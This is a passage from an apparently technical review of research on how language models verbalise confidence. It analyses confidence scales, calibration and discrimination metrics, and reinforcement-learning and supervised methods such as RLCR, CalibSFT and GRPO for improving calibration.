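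Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used meta-d′, a measure from psychology for two-choice tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In these tasks, d′ measures how well a person tells the two cases apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe it as how much of the available information the confidence ratings use, with a ratio of 1 meaning that they use all of it.

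Dai and Wang use a simple version of meta-d′. They convert each report to a number between 0 and 1 and call it high if it exceeds a cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95. Suppose 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have high confidence. These shares correspond to 0.84 and −0.25 on a standard bell curve, and meta-d′ is the difference, about 1.1. If right and wrong answers had high confidence equally often, meta-d′ would be zero.

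The table gives the average efficiency for the six models and a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It also lists which reports count as high on each scale:

| Scale | Average efficiency | High with cut-off 0.9 | High with cut-off 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

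All seven models had their highest efficiency on the 0–20 scale and their lowest on the 0–5 scale. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised efficiency by between 0.03 and 0.08. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gain was the same at higher temperatures, with a prompt that asked the model to act as a calibrated forecaster, and with the meanings of the scale's two ends swapped.

Greater resolution cannot explain this gain, because the 21 values from 0 to 20 correspond to the multiples of five from 0 to 100, which the models already used for about nine in ten reports. The models may have weaker habits for numbers such as 17 and 18 than for 85 and 90. On MMLU, the share of probability that Llama 4 Maverick gave to multiples of five fell from 92% on the 0-to-100 scale to 67% on the 0-to-20 scale. Part of this fall comes from the change of scale itself, since 95 is a multiple of five but its equivalent, 19, is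 not.

The gain may also come from the cut-offs, which divide each scale differently. With a cut-off of 0.9, only a 10 out of 10 counts as high, because a 9 is not above the cut-off, while on the 0-to-100 scale everything from 91 up counts as high. With a cut-off of 0.95, GPT-5.2's usual report of 95 counts as low. The study's tables give one figure per scale without stating which cut-off produced it.

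The choice of cut-off can change meta-d′ a great deal when a model uses only three confidence values, though it would make no difference if the confidence of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width. Suppose a model writes 90, 95 and 100 on 20%, 45% and 35% of its right answers, and on 50%, 25% and 25% of its wrong ones. Its meta-d′ is 0.84 with a cut-off of 90 and 0.29 with a cut-off of 95. The measured differences between the 0-to-20 and 0-to-100 scales were only 0.03 to 0.12.

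The efficiency ratio has a further problem, because none of the three datasets is a two-choice task. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that open-ended questions have no two-way decision from which to compute d′. If researchers compute both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, the ratio no longer measures how much of the available information a model uses. Dai and Wang's formulas compute both from stated confidence. The ratio can also be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), storing a model at a different numerical precision changed how four subject areas ranked by efficiency but not how they ranked by AUROC.

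AUROC needs no cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0-to-100 scale, where it conflicts with their other figures. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for two thirds of its answers. It was right on 83% of these and on 82% of all answers, so a stated 100 hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even if its lower values had sorted the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC could have reached only about 0.6. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.65 on the other two datasets, yet the reported average is 0.79. The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale is therefore worth testing but not yet established. The evidence for the clustering is stronger, since other studies found it too.

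### Shifted and irregular scales

In another experiment, Dai and Wang kept 100 as certainty and raised the number that stood for no confidence. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model halfway between no confidence and certainty should write 80. Average efficiency across the six models was 0.77 on the standard scale, 0.76 when the scale started at 20, 0.68 when it started at 40 and 0.58 when it started at 60.

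The models did not spread their reports over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the 0-to-100 scale and only about 3 on the 60-to-100 scale. For Qwen3-30B, the spread shrank from about 8 points to just over 1. This narrowing does not depend on a cut-off, but the cut-offs may exaggerate the drop in efficiency. If a model keeps writing 95, its reports count as high on a scale that starts at 20, where 95 is 0.94 of the way up, but not on one that starts at 60, where it is only 0.875 of the way up.

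A prompt could instead set a minimum confidence of 60 and keep the usual meaning, so 60 still stands for a 60% chance. The model would then not have to convert its confidence to unfamiliar numbers. Dai and Wang did not test this kind of restriction.

Models also tend to report round numbers on scales with unusual limits. On scales from 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79, between 69% and 83% of reports were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the allowed numbers are. Every model had lower efficiency on these scales than on the standard one. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% of reports were multiples of five, and 9% to 21% were clearly outside the permitted range. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced each model's efficiency by 0.02.

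*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested unusual scales on problems with a known correct probability. Four models read a short story containing a base rate and some evidence, then estimated the probability of an event. When the story gave percentages, their average error was 6.8 percentage points larger on scales from 0 to 13 and from 0 to 15 than on a scale from 0 to 100. When the story gave frequencies, it was 8.2 and 11.5 points larger, respectively. Rounding to whole numbers on these scales would add an average error of at most about 2 points, so most of the extra error must come from something else, such as difficulty converting to the unfamiliar range.

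When the story gave percentages, 31% of responses on the 0-to-100 scale repeated a number from it, compared with about 1% on the two smaller scales. The smaller scales still made the estimates worse. Discouraging a model from writing the numbers it tends to write therefore does not necessarily improve the probabilities it states.

### Calibration error on a clustered scale

When most reports share two or three values, ECE depends heavily on where the bin edges fall. Dai and Wang give these figures for GPT-5.2 on MMLU:

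| Scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |

On the 0-to-100 scale, ECE is 24% higher with 20 bins than with 10, although the paper's text gives a difference of about 13%. Twenty bins can separate confidences of 95 and 100, which 10 bins group together. Switching to equal-mass bins has a larger effect, lowering ECE with 10 bins from 0.082 to 0.051. On the 0-to-20 scale, the same switch changes ECE by only 0.006.

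All six models had their lowest ECE on the 0-to-20 scale, 0.02 to 0.04 below the figure for 0 to 100. This is weak evidence of better calibration, because the prompt defined only the two ends of the scale and did not describe the number as a probability. Dai and Wang chose to read 15 out of 20 as 75%, and assigning different probabilities to the numbers could correct such a reading on any scale. The models also received no reward for their reports, so the experiment does not show which scale would work best in training.

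### When nearly every answer gets the same number

Smaller models can be so consistently confident that their reports carry almost no information. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95% or higher, but the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, never stated a confidence below 50%.

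Relabelling could calibrate these reports, but it would not distinguish between answers with the same reported confidence. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, and most of this small improvement over chance came from the few lower-confidence reports.

Cacioli also tried ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With these, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. The prompt is a more likely cause than the words themselves, because it told the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above", with no reasoning or explanation, but did not ask it to answer the question first. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used verbal classes in a separate step, after the model had answered. Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale, although it used the upper end more, and had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

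Larger models can also report the maximum confidence for almost every answer. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All four models in that experiment answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. When Gemma chose from ten labelled confidence classes instead of giving a number, its reports varied enough for Kumaran to analyse them.

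Other recent models do much better on easier questions. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence on 99 trivia questions, and found AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors. The reported confidence still changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average when the researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for the chance of being wrong. Between 4% and 9% of the reports crossed a threshold of 0.8, which would change whether a program using that threshold accepted the answer.

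### Where the high numbers come from

A model's internal activations can contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not reflect. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on those activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports probe AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where small models' stated confidence was close to chance.

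Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, a signal for confidence formed at the line break just after the answer, and the model retrieved it later when stating its confidence. When they replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence answer to another question, the stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The model had therefore begun to assess its answer before it chose a confidence value.

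A model's stated confidence may reflect something other than the chance that its answer is right. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide later whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numbers and 0.13 for verbal classes, but only 0.02 for confidence computed from token probabilities.

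Stated confidence seems to reflect partly how ready a model is to stand by its answer, which could keep the numbers high even when the answer is doubtful. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This counts against a simpler explanation, in which stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness and models withhold an answer whenever it falls below some threshold.

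Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and measured how the models' preference for high over low confidence numbers changed. They searched using only cases in which the right answer lowered this preference. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the effect, and the components were largely the same across three datasets. These components responded to the answer the model had committed to, mostly regardless of whether it was right.

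Weakening the signal from ten of these components improved calibration without retraining. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But Llama's best Brier score, 0.146, came at a milder setting with an ECE of 0.06. At the setting with the lowest ECE, its Brier score was 0.161. Reaching the lowest ECE may therefore have removed useful differences in confidence between answers.

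Neither study establishes how models acquire these tendencies. Dai and Wang attribute the round numbers to their frequency in pretraining text. As evidence, they show that models which often write round numbers also give them high token probabilities, but this is nearly automatic when a model always writes its most likely token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining, especially on human preferences, strengthens the bias toward high confidence, but they did not compare the same model before and after that stage.

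## What happens when models are trained on different confidence scales

Reinforcement learning can change which confidence values a model tends to state only through differences in reward between those values. With whole percentages, the nearest allowed value is always within half a percentage point of the success probability p, so restricting the scale this way reduces the expected reward very little in theory. But a model that states a neighbouring value also loses almost no reward, so training has only a weak signal for correcting it.

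### How many answers it takes to tell neighbours apart

Suppose p is an allowed value and the model states p + d instead. Under the Brier score this costs d² on average, which is 0.01 for neighbouring tenths and 0.0001 for neighbouring percentages. But the difference in score on a single answer swings by 2d depending on whether that answer is right, so the average over N answers has a standard error of

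2d √(p(1 − p)/N).

The expected loss is as large as this error when

N = 4p(1 − p)/d².

At p = 0.7, the average loss from reporting a confidence one step off equals its standard error after N = 84 answers for steps of 0.1 and about 8,400 for steps of 0.01. A steeper reward does not reduce N. For a small error d, any smooth strictly proper reward has an expected loss of m(p)d²/2, and the loss differs by m(p)d between correct and incorrect answers, where m is the weight on the abstention bets. Both quantities are proportional to m(p), so it cancels out of N.

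These counts assume that the trainer grades both values on the same answers, as ConfTuner does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each response states one value and has its own outcome. Under RLCR, a right answer stated at 0.7 earns 1.4 more than a wrong one, and this random variation does not cancel when the trainer compares two responses. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.8 then takes about 9,500 responses at each value, and distinguishing 0.70 from 0.71 takes about 84 million. A model can learn from fewer responses if it treats neighbouring numbers alike, since a trend across many values is easier to detect than a difference between two adjacent ones.

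Large errors are much easier to correct, whether the scale is fine or coarse. A model that states 0.9 when p is 0.7 loses 0.04 on average, which equals the sampling error after only 21 shared answers. Weak incentives to choose between neighbouring confidence values can explain errors of a few percentage points, but not why a model keeps stating 0.95 when it is right half the time.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

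Many developers subtract a penalty when the trained model departs from the starting one, which helps to preserve its other skills. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for its output and the starting model's. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty. For stated confidence, it is

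new probability of c ∝ starting probability of c × exp(expected reward of c / β).

Suppose p is 0.73 and the starting model writes some habitual number 100 times as often as 0.73. The table gives the odds of the habitual number against 0.73 after training has fully converged:

| Habitual number | Expected reward lost | Odds with β = 0.001 | Odds with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0009 | 41 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
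| 0.80 | 0.0049 | 0.7 to 1 | 61 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0484 | almost 0 | 0.8 to 1 |

Even with the smaller penalty, the model keeps writing 0.70 far more often than 0.73, however long it trains. This does little harm, because 0.70 is nearly right. With the larger penalty, the model also keeps worse habits, such as writing 0.95 almost as often as 0.73. The smaller value is realistic, since *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used β = 0.001 to train a model to predict the results of biological experiments. If the algorithm also divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, small rewards grow and the same β has less effect.

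The KL penalty also helps by keeping some probability on every value that the starting model could write. Without it, the model maximizes expected reward by settling on one value. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in trained models to this objective, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. For confidence, the developer wants the model to settle on one value for each response, provided that it has tried the best value first.

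### Values the model rarely tries

Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, yet their models still used only a few confidence values. Before training, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

Wang and colleagues explain the persistence of this pattern with a bound on how fast training can change it. Suppose the model states value i with probability πᵢ, that value earns uᵢ on average, and the model's current mix of values earns J. The model computes πᵢ from a score for each value, called a logit, and the expected reward changes with that logit at the rate

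πᵢ (uᵢ − J).

The update therefore shrinks in proportion to πᵢ, no matter how good the value is. For example, if an answer has p = 0.6 and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.60 in 1%, stating 0.60 instead of 0.95 would improve the expected reward by 0.12, but the slope for the logit of 0.60 is only 0.0012. If the model stated the two values equally often, the slope would be 25 times as large. Under exact gradient steps, a value that starts at 0.1% of responses takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%.

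Sampling makes this worse. If the model answers each question eight times, there is a 92% chance that a value it states 1% of the time won't appear in any of the responses, leaving no direct evidence about that value in the group. The bound shows that learning is slow, but not that it is impossible. It also treats each value as a separate choice, whereas in a real network an update that lowers the probability of stating 0.95 may also raise the probability of other values.

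Wang and colleagues also show that, under the Brier score, a value the model never writes costs as much as one the developer forbids.

### Calibration improves while discrimination stalls

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, DCPO, and CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before its answer. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models stated fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average across the eight responses to a question. A model can lower its ECE by moving the confidence it usually states closer to its average accuracy, without learning which answers are wrong.

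On the test benchmarks, however, AUROC was higher after training. In mathematics it was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR. The mix of questions may explain why the benchmark results differ from the training curves. All three methods discard a question's responses when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If the training curves come from the remaining responses, they leave out the easiest and hardest questions, which are the simplest to tell apart.

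Discarding these groups also changes which confidence value earns the most reward. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. In the remaining groups, which contain both right and wrong responses, only 82% of its answers are right, so reporting 0.82 earns more reward than the honest 0.90. For a question it answers correctly 10% of the time, the best value is 0.18. This pull toward the middle may partly explain why the RLCR model's average confidence fell by only 10 percentage points between MATH-500, an easy benchmark, and MinervaMath, a hard one, while its accuracy fell by 39.

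### Spreading out the confidence first

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 questions and replaced the confidence in each response with

½ × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + ½ × (1 if this response is right, 0 if it is wrong).

On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20. Of the targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1. To spread the targets evenly, Wang and colleagues drew 349 examples for each of the 100 values (0.50 never occurs, because wrong answers get at most 0.49 and right ones at least 0.51). They trained the model to write confidence on all examples, but to write reasoning and answers only on the right ones, so that it would not learn to imitate mistakes.

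Before balancing, the average target for a question equals its success probability, so that probability is still the best single prediction under any strictly proper score. But the supervised stage trains the model to reproduce the target text, not to optimise such a score. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would therefore learn to write 0.70 in 40% of its responses and 0.20 in the other 60%. These values average to the correct 0.40, but their variance adds 0.06 to the expected Brier score. Reinforcement learning can remove this variance, because randomising never improves the expected reward. This may be one reason the two stages work well together.

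Results with different training targets support this reading. When Wang and colleagues used only the correctness of each response, so that every target was 0 or 1, the supervised model had a Brier score of 0.325 in mathematics. The score was 0.199 when they used only the question's success rate, and 0.177 when they used an equal mixture of the two.

They then applied five reinforcement learning methods to the original model and to the CalibSFT model. ReDoubt is their name for the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and C3RL uses the digits 0 to 9. The arrows show the change when training starts from CalibSFT, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others:

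| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

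Average accuracy rose slightly, by 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 on the other benchmarks. The improvement remained when the researchers repeated RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds. ECE fell in most combinations of method and benchmark (61 of 80). On DROP, a reading test, DCPO's ECE worsened from 0.02 to 0.14, while its AUROC improved from 0.59 to 0.76. The model trained without CalibSFT reported confidence values close to its average accuracy on that test.

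The gains matter for a program that accepts only confident answers. Wang and colleagues set a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among accepted mathematics answers would stay below 10%. The program could accept the RLCR model's answers to 31% of the questions, and to 63% after CalibSFT. On the other benchmarks, this share rose only from zero to 20%, even with an allowed error rate of 20%.

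After CalibSFT, the models used many more confidence values. For RLCR in mathematics, the share of reports using the three most common values fell from 68% to 21%. The effective number of values, an entropy-based measure that gives little weight to rare ones, rose from 7 to 49. Finer resolution alone cannot explain the improvement, because restricting reports to seven well-placed values loses very little. The problem was that the original model did not readily report low confidence.

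The contribution of the spread itself is less clear, because the supervised stage also teaches the model which answers tend to be wrong. That stage alone lowered ECE in mathematics from 0.344 to 0.142, about as far as RLCR alone did. Wang and colleagues compared balanced with unbalanced targets, but only before reinforcement learning. Balancing raised the effective number of confidence values from 3 to 30 and lowered ECE from 0.164 to 0.142, but made both AUROC and the Brier score slightly worse. A direct test of the exploration argument would continue training both models with the same reinforcement learning.

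CalibSFT also requires more compute. Sampling the responses took about 147 GPU-hours and the supervised training another 9, compared with 127 for a standard RLCR run. A developer can reuse the samples for other methods. The comparisons hold only the reinforcement learning stage equal, not the total compute.

### Four scales compared

Wang and colleagues also trained RLCR models on four scales, with and without CalibSFT. This is the most direct evidence on how the choice of scale affects training:

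| Scale | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.177 → 0.159 | 0.241 → 0.203 | 0.736 → 0.796 | 0.642 → 0.677 |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 0.147 → 0.141 | 0.263 → 0.167 | 0.790 → 0.841 | 0.670 → 0.694 |
| Steps of 0.05 | 0.141 → 0.121 | 0.328 → 0.193 | 0.818 → 0.861 | 0.687 → 0.712 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 0.141 → 0.086 | 0.328 → 0.182 | 0.818 → 0.863 | 0.687 → 0.713 |

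The figures without CalibSFT are identical for the two probability scales, almost certainly because they come from a single run. Both scales use the same prompt, which asks for a number with exactly two decimal places, and they differ only in how the supervised stage rounds its targets. Without CalibSFT, the experiment therefore compares only three distinct scales. It also never forbids a model trained in steps of 0.05 from writing 0.73.

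AUROC improves with finer scales, mostly between three words and ten digits. Some of this comes from ties. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a model divides that range into K equal parts, the highest possible AUROC is

5/6 − 1/(3K²),

which is 0.796 for three values, 0.830 for ten and 0.833 for a hundred. The measured differences are larger than this, as one would expect if the models leave some of their few values largely unused. Steps of 0.05 and 0.01 are practically equal, in theory and in the results.

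The ECE figures are harder to interpret because the evaluation counts "low", "medium" and "high" as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which caps stated confidence at 0.75. On GSM8K, where the main RLCR model got about 95% of the answers right, a model with the same accuracy but capped at 0.75 would have an ECE of at least 0.20. On difficult benchmarks, the cap hides overconfidence. With the main RLCR model's accuracies on the eight non-mathematical benchmarks, a model that always wrote "high" would have an average ECE of about 0.33, which is as good as the result for two-decimal numbers without CalibSFT. If it always stated 0.95 instead, its average ECE would be 0.51.

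Without CalibSFT, the three words therefore had the lowest ECE on unfamiliar questions at least partly because their top value is so low. Giving "high" a value of 0.95 would change the result without changing any response. The digits can reach 1 because Wang and colleagues divide them by nine.

With CalibSFT, ECE in mathematics falls steadily as the scale becomes finer, from 0.159 to 0.086. Rounding to steps of 0.05 moves a confidence by at most 0.025, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.121 at that scale and 0.086 with steps of 0.01. On the other benchmarks, the digits have the lowest ECE at 0.167, followed by steps of 0.01 at 0.182. Gaps of this size may be chance, since two RLCR runs without CalibSFT that seem to use the same settings had different ECEs on these benchmarks, 0.312 in the main comparison and 0.328 in the scale comparison. Brier scores for each scale,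 or ECE after relabelling each value with its measured accuracy, would have allowed a fairer comparison.

### Supervised training on a few levels

Earlier supervised work found similar calibration whether models expressed confidence in words or numbers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, GPT-3 learned to state either a whole percentage or one of five words. Each word covered a fifth of the scale and counted as the midpoint of that fifth. The training label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of arithmetic question. The words didn't need to describe confidence, since "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked slightly better than an ordered series from "lowest" to "highest". This fits the reward, which depends only on the number attached to a label.

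The finetuned GPT-3 also seemed to state a percentage only if that exact value had appeared in its training data. Supervised examples can thus restrict the scale even when the prompt does not. This is a reason to spread the targets out, as CalibSFT does.

Other researchers fix a short list of expressions from the start. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses 16 expressions, from "certain" to "impossible". *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) uses five levels of equal width, from "very low" to "very high confidence". In that paper, Hager, Mueller and colleagues sample 100 answers to each question and count how often each answer occurs. They convert this frequency into a probability that the answer is right, using a correction learned from known answers. Then they train the model to write the matching level after its answer.

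With Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC rose from 0.55 with prompting alone to 0.74 on MMLU, and from 0.55 to 0.78 on SocialIQA, a test about social situations. With Ministral-8B, it rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and from 0.54 to 0.63 on the same tests. But Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61% to 53%. Hager and colleagues don't report ECE because their five levels have no obvious numerical values. The effect of counting "high" as 0.75 in the comparison of four scales supports that caution. They mention that the number and widths of the levels could be different, but they test only one setup, so their results don't show whether five levels is a good choice.

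The CalibSFT experiments also show why the method treats right and wrong responses differently. In a smaller model, adding up to three wrong answers per question to the training data raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%. A model needs examples of wrong answers to learn when to state low confidence, but if it also learns to write those answers, it makes more mistakes.

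### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Bereket and Leskovec instead attribute overconfidence after reinforcement learning to the way GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. In their experiments, the model predicts an event rather than judging its own answer, so all responses in a group share the same outcome.

Suppose these responses state values close to c, with a small spread s. If the event happens, stating a confidence higher by d gains about f′(c)d, and the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about f′(c)s. Dividing one by the other leaves d/s. If the event does not happen, the same calculation gives a loss of d/s. The expected gain is therefore

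p(d/s) − (1 − p)(d/s) = (2p − 1)d/s.

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, regardless of c. The division cancels the differences in slope that made the reward proper, so the model does best by moving to one end of the scale.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event and 99 allowed values from 0.01 to 0.99. With a log-score reward, GRPO drove the predictions to 0.99 for events with a probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for the rest, giving an ECE of 0.24. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict, as a percentage from 1 to 99, whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated predictions. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for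 the Brier score but did not train models with it.

The starting model's habits cannot explain these differences, because only the algorithm changed. The division cannot explain the gains from CalibSFT, because Wang and colleagues kept it in both arms and changed only the starting model. Lopsided rewards can also bias confidence, as Tan and colleagues showed, but they cannot explain any of these results because each comparison used the same reward throughout.

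The bias should be weaker under RLCR. Each response in RLCR has its own answer, so right and wrong responses often occur in the same group and share one standard deviation. The cancellation occurs in groups where every response is right or every response is wrong. In the study by Wang and colleagues, RLCR, CoCA and DCPO discarded those groups, while C3RL kept them. Without CalibSFT, C3RL had the highest ECE of the five methods, and 83% of its reports in mathematics were the same value. This is consistent with the division causing the overconfidence, but C3RL also has a different reward and a coarser scale.

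Training four models with the same reward, and keeping all groups, could separate the two causes. Two models would start from the original model and two from CalibSFT, with one of each pair trained with the division and the other without it. If the division is the cause, confidence should move toward the ends of the scale as training continues, even from the CalibSFT start, and removing the division should be enough to fix this. If the cause is how the model reported confidence before this training, models that start from the original should keep using the same few values with or without the division.

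The training curves suggest that the two experiments had different problems. In the gene experiment, the reward on held-out questions began to fall early in GRPO training, while in Wang and colleagues' runs, ECE improved at first but stopped improving well above zero. Longer training might overcome the starting habits without a supervised stage. The gene model reached its ECE of 0.04 on a scale of 99 values after 180 steps of 512 questions each, while Wang and colleagues trained for 160 steps of 64 questions each.
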